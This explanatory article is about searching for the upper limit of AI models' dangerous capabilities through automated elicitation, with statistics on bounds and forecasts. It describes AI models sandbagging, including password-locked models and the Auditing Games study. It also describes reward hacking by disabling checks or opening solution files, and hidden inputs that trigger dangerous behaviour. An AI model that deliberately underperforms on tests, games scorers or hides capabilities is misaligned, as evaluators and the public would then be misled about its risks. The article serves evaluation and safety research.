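# Automated capability elicitation: searching for the upper limit of an AI model's dangerous capabilities

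## Why a low score on a danger test may mislead

A low score on a test for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, can result from testers handling the artificial intelligence (AI) model badly rather than from the model's limits. Developers and government institutes run these tests and use the scores to inform decisions about capability restraint, which means delaying, limiting or stopping the development or release of a model because of the danger it poses. Automated capability elicitation addresses the problem of misleading low scores by using software to search for the conditions under which a model does a task as well as it can.

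To test a model for a dangerous capability, testers assemble tasks from a hazardous field, or harmless stand-ins for them, have the model attempt each one, and count the successes. An automatic check, called a scorer, decides whether each attempt succeeded. It may compare the answer with a key or run the code that the model wrote. For long answers, the scorer is often a second language model that follows a marking scheme. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the fields that need such tests: cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research, and the ability to operate autonomously. It also notes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Its example is a system that gave out dangerous instructions whenever a request was in an unusual encoding, a weakness discovered only after release.

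### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a model can do, while a propensity is something it tends to do. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) pointed out that regulators and funders pushed capability testing forward before anyone had looked hard at what a capability is. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses one workable definition from the theory of psychological measurement, in which a capability is a latent property that explains and predicts success across tasks. "Latent" means that testers infer the property from the pattern of passes and failures rather than observing it directly. The property is also monotonic, meaning that having more of it never makes success less likely. Propensities are not monotonic, because a model can be too cautious or too reckless for a task and does best somewhere in between.

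What a model does in a test can differ from what it is able to do. *PropensityBench* (2025) gave models access to dangerous tools and recorded whether they would use them. Some models rarely did under standard conditions, such as OpenAI's o3 at 2.2% and o4-mini at 7.8%, but models used the tools much more often under pressure, at rates as high as 59.3%. A model's general capability was a poor predictor of how it would behave.

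Whether a model's propensity matters as well as its capability depends on the threat. If a criminal uses the model as a tool, the criminal supplies the intent, so the main question is what the model can do once someone has overcome its reluctance. If the worry is that the model will cause harm unprompted, propensity matters too. Capability tests are meant to measure ability alone, but they measure it through behaviour, so propensity also affects the score.

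### Three readings of a low score

Suppose a model solves 6 tasks out of 100. Perhaps it cannot do the other 94. If so, the low score is good news, because no prompt, tool or extra training available to people who might misuse the model would raise it much.

A model may also score low because the testers did not give it the means to do better. Elicitation is any procedure applied to a trained model to make it perform as well as it can on a task. Under-elicitation is testing that draws out less than the model could do with means available to the people of concern, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the score that better elicitation would reach. This gap can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI capability, cites 2024 work by the evaluation group METR in which the way testers elicited a model affected performance on certain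 multi-step tasks far more than the model's version did. The way a model is hosted may also lower its score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which joins nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that a hosting company may serve a model in a degraded state because of software bugs or compression of its weights, and that the overall score will rarely reveal this.

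A model may also score low because it refused or held back. Developers train models to decline hazardous requests, and a refusal scores zero even when the model knows the answer. *FUSE* (2026) therefore argues that testers should measure hazardous knowledge, refusal and the harmfulness of answers separately, since none of them determines the others. For example, a model that refuses nearly every request may still give usable help on the few it answers. Testers can avoid refusals by using a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests.

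A model may score low on a danger test because it is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which researchers prompted language models to do badly specifically on dangerous-capability tests. Those experiments show that a model can sandbag selectively when instructed to, but not how often it would do so on its own. Concern has still grown because models now distinguish tests from real use more often, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

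All three explanations can apply to different tasks in the same test. Reading the transcripts helps to tell them apart. Refusals usually contain recognisable phrases, and a model that misread the instructions or lacked a tool tends to repeat the same clumsy mistakes. Sandbagging may leave no trace. NAAIMES cautions that a model may recognise that it is being tested without writing so. The remedies differ too. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes elicitation meant to simulate a human adversary, who might add tools or training, from elicitation meant to cover a model that behaves worse in deployment than in the test.

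### One model, four scores

A hypothetical example shows how much a model's score can depend on the help it gets. Testers have 100 exercises, each asking the model to find the flaw in a small practice program. They give the same model progressively more help.

| What the testers supplied | Exercises solved |
|---|---|
| A bare prompt, one attempt | 6 |
| Tools for running the program, one attempt | 24 |
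| The same tools, ten attempts | 44 |
| The same tools, ten attempts, after fine-tuning | 71 |

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, in this case on separate exercises with worked solutions.

The third row uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p were 0.24 on every exercise, ten attempts at each would solve about 94 of the 100. The invented model solves far fewer because its chance of success varies between exercises. It always solves 4 exercises, solves 40 of them half the time, and never solves the other 56. One attempt at each exercise therefore solves 4 + 20 = 24 on average, and ten attempts solve almost exactly 44. Further attempts would add almost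 nothing, but fine-tuning makes another 27 exercises solvable.

Which of the four numbers reflects the model's true capability depends on who is using it. A person who can easily check each answer and loses nothing by failing effectively has ten attempts or more, while an intruder whose first mistake sets off an alarm has one. The last row applies to people who hold the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or can pay for a service that fine-tunes it. Testers have to decide which user's means they are imitating before they can call a score too low.

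### How much elicitation can add

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described its elicitation practice in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in its *Science of Evaluations* series on 16 July 2025. The techniques AISI lists include prompts that encourage a model to break a problem down, tools, scaffolds, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise one another. AISI calls the work part science and part craft, and says that methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. It asks researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study and record failures as well as successes. It also asks them to consider who the attacker is, since malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources.

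According to the same post, elicitation can improve performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, the computation used to train the model. These figures almost certainly come from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which gives matching ones.

To compare very different techniques in a common unit, Davidson and colleagues took a model trained with compute C, applied an enhancement, and estimated the compute C′ that an unenhanced model would need to match the improved score. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outscored GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute. Toolformer's gain on those tests was therefore above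 20. It gained nothing on translation, despite having a translation tool.

Most of the enhancements they surveyed matched the gain from more than 5 times the compute, and some from more than 20 times, so "between five and twenty" is a loose paraphrase. These figures are lower bounds, because a small enhanced model that beats a large plain one shows only that the gain exceeds the ratio between their compute. One estimate, for instruction-following, was above 3,900 times, though they called that metric overly optimistic because the training had optimised for it directly.

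There are also reasons to discount the figures. Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on published results, whose authors had an incentive to choose tests that made their methods look good. Many of the models compared were not trained in the most compute-efficient way, which distorts the ratio. For most scaffolds, they could not compute a gain because a model without the scaffold cannot do the task at any size. They also suspected that combining enhancements brings diminishing returns.

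The main limitation of these estimates is that they describe techniques and models from 2020 to 2023. In the original study, asking a model to reason step by step improved results on many tests as much as increasing compute more than ninefold, but Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains with more recent models. Developers have since built many of these techniques into their products. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting models work through intermediate steps before answering. Multiplying a current model's score by a 2023 factor would therefore count part of the gain twice. The finding about how little compute the techniques require is probably more useful today. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, which means that many people who could never train such a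 model could still improve one.

### The search loop

There are soon too many ways of eliciting a capability for people to test by hand. Ten prompts, five scaffolds, four sets of tools and three computing budgets make 600 combinations, and trying each combination once on each of 100 exercises takes 60,000 attempts. In automated search, a program or AI agent proposes ways of eliciting the capability, tests them, keeps the best and repeats the process.

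The loop has four parts. A proposer suggests a configuration, either by drawing from a list at random or by using a language model to read failed attempts and rewrite the instructions. The target model, whose capability the testers want to measure, attempts the tasks under that configuration. A scorer then scores the attempts, and a selection rule determines which configurations go forward to the next round and when to stop.

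The proposer can vary five things:

- prompts, including their wording, format and worked examples
- scaffolds
- tools
- the computing budget, which covers the number of attempts and the token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write on one task before it is stopped)
- the model's weights, through fine-tuning

Changing a prompt costs almost nothing beyond the attempts themselves. Changing the weights requires a training run and the access to carry one out.

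A search that keeps only changes that immediately raise the score may miss later gains that depend on the discarded changes. Davidson and colleagues reproduce a sequence of results from AlphaCode, a 2022 program-writing system, whose developers made six changes, each added to the previous ones. The share of problems solved went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. Such a search would have discarded the three changes that lowered the score, though the sequence alone doesn't show whether the later gains depended on them.

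The search can also pick a winner by luck. In the invented example, suppose that all 600 configurations are equally good and solve 24 exercises on average. The best of them would still score about 34 by chance. Testers therefore guide the search with a development set of tasks and measure the winner on a held-back test set. NAAIMES calls failure to separate the two one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests two to five tasks for first exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final measurement, but it notes that the absolute number of tasks matters more than the percentages. Even a score measured this way is only a lower bound on the capability, because the search may have missed a better configuration.

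### What each error costs

When testers miss a dangerous capability, the low score gives false reassurance. The developer can then release the model with weak safeguards, and someone more patient than the testers can find the capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests of misuse work only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. This is hard for a team with a few weeks and a fixed budget, which explains much of the interest in automation.

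Overstating a model's dangerous capabilities causes needless delay. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer that holds a model back for further testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. The public also waits longer for any benefits from the model. Policymakers, Bengio and colleagues write, must choose between acting early on limited evidence, which can entrench ineffective measures, and waiting for proof, which leaves society exposed. Several companies faced a version of this problem in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards.

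Better elicitation does not automatically reduce both errors. A search keeps whatever the scorer passes, and models sometimes pass by finding the answer online, disabling a failing check or opening a solution file left in the test environment. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task. An automated loop that runs thousands of attempts and builds on the highest-scoring ones is much more likely to find and exploit such a loophole than a person trying a dozen prompts. Testers therefore need to read the successful transcripts as closely as the failed ones.

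## What a search can and cannot prove about a maximum

If the scorer records only genuine successes, a search shows that the model can do at least as well as it did with the best method found. A developer deciding whether to release the model also needs to know whether it could do much better with a method nobody tried, which is harder to establish.

### Capability under a budget

Take a fixed target model, a kind of task and a scorer. Let e stand for an elicitation method, meaning one complete choice of prompt, scaffold, tools, number of attempts and fine-tuning. Let S(e) be the model's average score with that method on fresh tasks, and c(e) the method's cost. The model's capability under a budget B is then:

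C(B) = the highest S(e) among all methods e with c(e) ≤ B

If testers try methods e₁ to eₙ, all within the budget, their best result cannot exceed C(B), because the definition covers all of those methods. It may still fall far short. In the invented example of the 100 exercises, testers who stopped at ten attempts per exercise would have missed everything fine-tuning adds.

The resources counted have to include those spent finding a method as well as those spent running it. A prompt that spells out the solution to an exercise is easy to send, but someone had to solve the exercise first. Scoring on fresh tasks deals with most such cases, since the solution to one exercise rarely helps with the next. The resources required also change over time. Once a skilled team publishes a technique that took it three months to develop, an attacker can obtain it with almost no effort, so the capability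 available on a small budget can jump without any change to the model.

A bigger budget can never lower C(B), because it allows everything that a smaller one did. But the ranking of two systems can change with the budget. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026), a preprint by a master's student, defines capability at a budget in much the same way and proves that an upgrade can expand what a system could eventually do while making it worse at a given budget. A new model that scores below its predecessor on the testers' budget may therefore overtake it on an attacker's.

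The methods that testers have tried give a lower bound on the model's capability. Liu also derives an upper bound, but the proof assumes that testers already know their methods are within a stated distance of the best possible. An ordinary search gives them no way of knowing this, so they still can't bound the capability from above.

A success is therefore much stronger evidence than a failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's laboratory, expresses the difference as a change in odds. If a procedure wrongly reports success 1% of the time, one reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by about 100. Failures on a fixed set of prompts, however many there are, barely change the odds that the model could succeed under some other procedure, because a capable model would probably have failed on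 those prompts too.

### Why the winning score is too high

Even the lower bound is unreliable if testers take it from the development set, as the 600 equal configurations showed. The size of the error depends on the number of candidates and tasks. Suppose testers try 100 prompts on 50 tasks each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 30%. The measured rates will vary by chance, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent results is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean. The top-scoring prompt will therefore score about 30 + 2.5 × 6.5 = 46%, although it is no better than the others.

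Testers who reported 46% as a lower bound would overstate what any of their prompts can do. If they ran the winning prompt on 200 new tasks, it would score around 30%, give or take 3 points.

In practice some prompts are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for that part. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true success rates and u the standard deviation of the chance error specific to each candidate. On average, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is s² / (s² + u²). In the example above, s is zero and the whole lead is luck. If s were 6.5 points, equal to u, the winner would lead the average by about 23 points, and about half of that would be real. Error that all the candidates share, for instance because the chosen tasks happen to be easy,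 does not affect which one wins, but it does distort the score.

Hu and Tang also measured the bias in working search loops. They had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for classifying text and solving school mathematics problems. In every round, the loop kept any rewrite that scored higher on the same small set of tasks. In preregistered runs, the final score on those tasks exceeded accuracy on held-out tasks by 13 to 20 points when 16 tasks guided the search, and by 1 to 5 points when 256 did. They found the same bias in two existing prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2, whose gains on 16 tasks were overstated by up to 26 and 7 points respectively.

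Over whole runs, stricter rules for accepting a rewritten instruction did no better than keeping whichever version scored higher. It worked better to score the first and last instructions on 64 tasks that the search had never used. This removed the average bias in the reported gain, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. These were harmless tasks and small models, but a search on a test of dangerous capabilities also picks the highest of several noisy scores. The problem is worst where each task is expensive to write, because testers have few tasks to divide between the development set and the test set.

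### What a run of failures rules out

Many danger tests matter most when the model never succeeds. Suppose a model fails in all 60 runs of a test. If its true success rate per run is p, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)^60. This chance is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most 4.9%.

A 4.9% chance of success per attempt offers little reassurance if someone can try repeatedly, because 100 independent attempts would include at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − 0.049)^100, which is more than 99%. Testers can use the same arithmetic to calculate how many failures they would need to see before making a stronger claim.

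| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate per run (95% confidence) | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

The last column is a worst case because it assumes that every task has the same small chance of success. Repeated attempts add less when the chance varies between tasks, as in the example of the 100 exercises. How much they add depends on how many tasks have a small but nonzero chance of success.

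Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, therefore estimate the whole spread of success rates across tasks. The usual alternative is to plot the success rate against the number of attempts and extend the line, but the slope can differ between the early and later parts of the curve. Kazdan's team instead fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the counts of successes on each task, and spends more of the budget on the hardest tasks. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used a similar model to predict success over 1,000 attempts from 100. They report an average error of 1.66 percentage points in their abstract but 1.25 in their introduction.

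Both methods assume that attempts are independent and have a fixed chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues note that this assumption doesn't hold for a model that reflects on its mistakes or repairs its code after seeing an error message. An attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer attempts than the formula predicts.

Testers can also overstate how much evidence they have. Sixty runs may consist of six groups of ten closely related prompts, and a model that fails on one prompt in a group tends to fail on the others. Kaur applies a standard correction that divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 60 runs carry roughly as much information as 32 independent ones. The upper limit on the success rate then rises from 4.9% to about 9%, though Kaur warns that using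 the corrected number in place of the actual number of runs is only approximate.

Automated search is a more extreme case. Kaur argues that when each prompt depends on the replies to earlier prompts, the whole campaign counts as one trial. A search that sends 10,000 prompts and finds nothing is therefore one failed trial. To run a second, the testers must start again with a different random seed or operator and carry nothing over from the first.

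One failed campaign can still be strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability if the search nearly always succeeds against models that have it. To measure how often it succeeds, testers need a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the capability. Suppose the search succeeds against such models 90% of the time and reports success against models without the capability 10% of the time, perhaps because it sometimes fools the scorer. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely with an incapable model as with a capable one, so the odds that the tested model has the capability fall to a ninth of their previous value. If the false-success rate were 85%, the odds would fall by only a third.

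Developers can use this to decide how many campaigns they need. Suppose a developer starts with even odds of danger and considers a missed danger 100 times as bad as a needless delay. Under Kaur's decision rule, the odds of danger must fall at least a hundredfold before release. Two failed campaigns reduce them by a factor of 81 and three by a factor of 729, so the developer needs three.

The calculation depends on how closely the control resembles the model being tested. The search is less likely to succeed on a model that hides its ability when it recognises a test than on an openly capable reference model. Separate campaigns may also share a weakness, such as a missing tool, that repeating them will not expose. Kaur found that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them.

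### Arguments for an upper bound

Testers can work around the missing upper bound by comparing their search with an attacker's instead of with the best possible method. If they have more skill, time, computing power and access than any likely attacker, they will probably find whatever the attacker would. For this argument to hold, they need only get at least as close to C(B) as the attacker does.

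Joshua Clymer, in an essay for Redwood Research, calls this human-bounding elicitation because it bounds what human users can extract from a model. He imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors who play the attacker, standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and are likely to be more skilled. They can also read the same published research on scaffolds and fine-tuning, and they may have a helpful-only model.

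The comparison is much weaker against a state with its own research programme. It also weakens when there are many attackers, because only the most successful one matters. If 300 amateurs try independently, and each has a 1% chance of finding a method the testers missed, the chance that at least one finds it is about 95%. That person may then publish it for everyone else.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an audit of company policies, checks whether developers justify this comparison with attackers. It gave one company 75% for tying its elicitation effort to attackers' resources, but recommended more detail on those resources.

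Attackers will also gain better scaffolds and training methods over time, so a red team that is stronger than today's attackers may be weaker than next year's. Clymer limits his argument to stationary deployments, in which the model and its environment stay fixed. He doubts that any developer can build a stand-in for the entire machine learning research community.

He suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed periods and repeating the tests as methods improve. This works if the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it after a bad result. Once the weights are public, a later test can still reveal a danger, but the developer cannot recall the copies.

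Testers may also point out that the score has stopped rising. Suppose the last 60 proposals in a search all failed to improve on the best score. If the proposals come independently from the same source, the calculation for 60 failed runs applies again. The chance that the next proposal improves on the best score could still be 4.9%, in which case another 100 proposals would have a 99% chance of producing an improvement.

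A search may also stop improving because it has kept a prompt that scored well by luck. The prompt that appeared to score 46% but truly scores 30% will usually look better on the development set than a later prompt with a true rate of 40%, so the search will reject the later one. Hu and Tang found patterns consistent with this, such as smaller overstatements when a rewrite had to beat an earlier winner, but did not isolate the cause. In the one setting where they drew fresh tasks for every round, the final result was no better.

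Experiments that vary the computing budget can show how often scores level off. But a plateau is evidence only about the kinds of method the search program can generate. A program that only rewrites prompts never tries fine-tuning, so its plateau doesn't show how much fine-tuning would raise the score.

The remaining argument is that testers can add a safety margin to cover what testing has missed. They might measure 20%, add 15 percentage points for what better elicitation might gain, and treat the model as if it scored 35%. Clymer accepts this reasoning in principle, as long as the margin is large enough to cover the remaining underperformance.

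Choosing the margin is difficult because past elicitation gaps come from other models, tasks and techniques. The gap can also widen suddenly on long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model must get every one right. At 70% reliability per step it completes the task 3% of the time, and at 90% it completes it 35% of the time. Adding a margin of 15 points to the 3% score would give an estimate of only 18%. Testers can reduce the problem by measuring each step separately and applying the margin to the per-step scores, if they know what the steps are.

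### When inputs in deployment unlock the behaviour

A stronger red team does not address every source of error. A model might fail throughout testing and then perform dangerously well in deployment because some input there triggers the behaviour, even if no user is trying to extract it. Clymer calls the attempt to bound this error generalization-bounding elicitation. Comparing the skill of testers and attackers is not enough for this, because the error depends on how the model's behaviour carries over from test inputs to deployment inputs.

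Inputs that rarely occur but trigger dangerous behavior are hard to find for anyone who can only send prompts and read replies. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except on certain triggering inputs. If these make up a fraction ε of the test inputs, testers need about 3/ε random tests for a 95% chance of hitting one. If one input in 10,000 is a trigger, they need about 30,000 tests.

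Choosing inputs cleverly does not help much in Srivastava's worst case, where triggers are placed at random. Each query has the same chance ε of hitting a trigger regardless of earlier replies, so m queries find one with probability at most mε. A real model's replies may contain hints that a search could follow, so this bound limits what testers can guarantee but does not predict how well they will usually do. Random placement also makes triggers as rare in deployment, on average, as in testing. To show that a trigger can be nearly impossible to find in testing yet common in deployment, Srivastava has to assume that someone in deployment holds secret information, such as a cryptographic key, that activates it.

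Since testers cannot try every input, Clymer proposes that they build a pessimistic stand-in for the deployed model. They would elicit the capability as fully as they can, then assume the deployed model might perform that well whenever the right input appears.

The first is to prompt a helpful-only model. Training a model to follow all instructions should remove habits that show up across many tasks, such as a general reluctance to do anything harmful. It may not remove underperformance that appears only on a few important tasks, because the training may never include those tasks.

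The second approach is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous capability and measure the result on separate tasks. This works only if any underperformance on the test tasks also appears on the training tasks, the training signal penalises it, and the training removes it. To test whether fine-tuning removes sandbagging, researchers deliberately hide capabilities in models, but Clymer worries more about ordinary failures that involve no deceit.

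Human demonstrations may teach the model a worse way of working. Clymer cites RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained to copy the experts might give up a strategy that suits it better. If people grade the model's work instead, they may not recognise that an unfamiliar strategy is good, and the training may teach the model to exploit their mistakes.

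Reinforcement learning rewards success without prescribing a method, so it doesn't need demonstrations. But it can only strengthen strategies that the model tries at least occasionally. If the best strategy is one of a vast number and neither the model nor its trainers come up with it, training never rewards it.

There may also be too little data, since experts are expensive and a handful of demonstrations may not be enough to bring out a complex skill. Training also does little to correct rare lapses, because underperforming on one task in a thousand barely lowers a model's average training score. If success on that one task would be dangerous, the risk is large even though the average error is small.

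Finally, some abilities may not come directly from training. Clymer gives the example of a future model that learns while it works by updating an internal memory. Training over a few days might produce a general ability to learn that also works over a month. Developers may be unable to train over a month because the usual methods become unstable on very long sequences. A fine-tuned model could then score poorly on a task that the same model would master after weeks of use.

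### Forecasting from the extremes of a small sample

A deployed model may receive millions of times as many prompts as testers can try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the highest-risk prompts in a small test to estimate the risk of the worst prompt in a much larger set.

A prompt that fails once may still succeed occasionally. Its elicitation probability is the chance that the model produces a specified behaviour in reply. Measuring this probability for each of 1,000 prompts may show that a few have a one in 10,000 chance of success and most have practically none, even if no prompt succeeds during the test.

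Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They then assume that the scores have a Gumbel tail, a common pattern in which the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls along a straight line:

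log(share above ψ) = b − aψ

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. About 1/n of all prompts should score at least as high as the worst prompt among n, so the method sets the share to 1/n, which gives ψ = (log n + b) / a. Converting this score back to a probability gives the forecast.

Suppose, for example, that the top 1% of prompts begins at an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% at 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in the number of prompts then shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If this trend continues, the next two tenfold increases shrink it to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst prompt among 100,000 would therefore succeed about 1.7% of the time, although the worst prompt in a test of 1,000 succeeded only about once in 10,000 attempts.

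Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 test prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, all from 2024. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular answer, which is quick to compute but misses correct answers that are worded differently. A smaller experiment that sampled whole replies also gave fairly accurate forecasts.

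A forecast that is too low in a third of cases still needs a safety margin when it informs decisions to hold a model back. The line is fitted to only ten points, so a chance cluster of bad prompts can tilt it. The test may also be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the linear relationship holds. Jones and colleagues' largest comparison sets were about 1,000 times the size of the test, so they never checked a forecast at the scale of real deployment.

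The method also assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that users do not adapt to the model's replies. According to Jones and colleagues, searching directly for the worst prompt can find cases too rare to arise in use, and can miss common ones if it optimises the wrong thing. Forecasts can also help guide the search. Given small samples from a cheap and an expensive prompt-writing model, the forecasts identified the better one to run at scale 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the choice made more than a 100-fold difference.

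The forecast assumes that prompts are independent, but in an automated search each prompt builds on what worked before. An attacker running such a search could therefore achieve more with 100,000 prompts than the forecast for that number.

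## Experiments with capabilities hidden on purpose

When testers elicit a capability from an ordinary model, they cannot tell how close their best score is to the model's limit, because nobody knows how well the model could have done. Researchers can get round this by making a positive control, a model with a capability they have hidden themselves. They take a model that does a task well, train it to do the task badly unless the prompt contains a password, and then measure how much of the lost performance each elicitation method recovers without the password.

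### Planting a hidden capability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design. The paper distinguishes possessing a capability from exhibiting it. By its definition, a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, it is reasonable to ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but not to paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt. A capability is hidden from testers when a reasonable prompt would elicit it but they don't know that prompt.

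Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model by training it to give a strong model's answer when a question began and ended with the password, and to imitate a much weaker model when the password was missing. Most of the questions without the password contained a wrong one, such as a remark about swordfish or the opening moves of a chess game, so that the model would react only to the right phrase.

Anyone who has the password can then measure both scores, and the recovery rate of an elicitation method is the share of the gap that it closes:

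recovery rate = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (password score − locked score)

If a model scores 31% when locked and 58% with the password, a prompt that raises it to 45% has recovered 14 of the 27 missing points, or about 52%. This recovery rate can exceed 100%, because fine-tuning may add new skill as well as unlock hidden skill. The model's true maximum may therefore be higher than its password score, but testers know it can certainly reach that score, which is much more than they know about an ordinary model.

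### Demonstrations and rewards

Greenblatt and colleagues ran most of their experiments on four tasks: writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. The locked models came from the Deepseek and Mistral families and had about seven billion weights each. In most cases they imitated Pythia-1B, a much smaller model. The researchers used separate sets of problems for locking, elicitation and the final measurement.

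Supervised fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well. On tasks that need a long answer, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, probably because a single-letter answer contains less information than a worked solution and is easier to memorise.

The exception was explaining mistakes in code, where scores rose quickly but stopped well short of the password score, no matter how many reference explanations the researchers supplied. The researchers had used reinforcement learning to produce the hidden skill, and the model probably couldn't imitate the reference explanations closely. Nearly all the performance returned when the demonstrations came from the strong model that the locked one had learned to copy. Testers of an ordinary model have no such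 source and cannot tell whether their demonstrations suit the model.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. After training on answers from Llama 7B, a mediocre model for these tasks, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their password scores. In its 2024 tests of Claude 3, Anthropic elicited dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that the fine-tuned score may have been too low if the earlier model was much weaker at the task.

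Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others. A model locked on both mathematics and programming recovered in both after training on either, and the pattern was similar but less even across exam subjects. This held even when each subject had its own password, though the locks with several passwords were weaker from the start, which makes that result less impressive.

Greenblatt and colleagues used several forms of reinforcement learning for cases where testers have no demonstrations and can only tell right answers from wrong ones. In the simplest, the researchers had the locked model attempt 640 problems, trained it on 64 of its best answers, and repeated the cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining mistakes. It did much worse on mathematics, because Pythia-1B is so bad at mathematics that a model imitating it almost never produced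 a correct solution to reward. A little supervised training on medium-quality answers beforehand often led to high scores in fewer steps.

Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that these models were a poor test of prompting, because nobody had tried to make the locks resist clever prompts. *The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, used sturdier locks based on circuit breaking, an existing technique for making models refuse harmful requests more reliably. The study compared several methods, including worked examples in the prompt, fine-tuning, and steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs. Steering failed on the models with sturdier locks, but fine-tuning still worked. *Exploration Hacking* (2026), by Jang, Falck and colleagues, summarises the study's overall result as showing that fine-tuning methods are generally the most effective.

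### Looking for sandbagging without knowing where it is

The researchers in both studies knew which models had hidden capabilities, but testers of a new model don't know whether it has any. They also have to avoid accusing an ordinary model of sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, published by AISI with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic in December 2025, put testers in that position. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which underperformed unless they received a password. A blue team of similar size had to decide which models were sandbagging and on which tests. To win, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagging model and at 50% or less for every ordinary one, with evidence that a referee could follow.

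In the final game, the red team made two sandbagging models from Llama 3.3 70B by training them to imitate the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar underperformed broadly, while Oak underperformed only on security puzzles in which a model uses software tools to find a hidden string of text. Oak performed better when its password was present, which was an indentation of two spaces instead of the usual four in the descriptions of its tools.

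| Test | Cedar as tested | Cedar with password | Llama 70B before locking | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 75% | 90% | 89% | 61% |
| Programming | 44% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Security puzzles | 31% | 58% | 56% | 21% |
| Science questions | 37% | 45% | 49% | 30% |
| Noughts and crosses | 59% | 96% | 100% | 97% |

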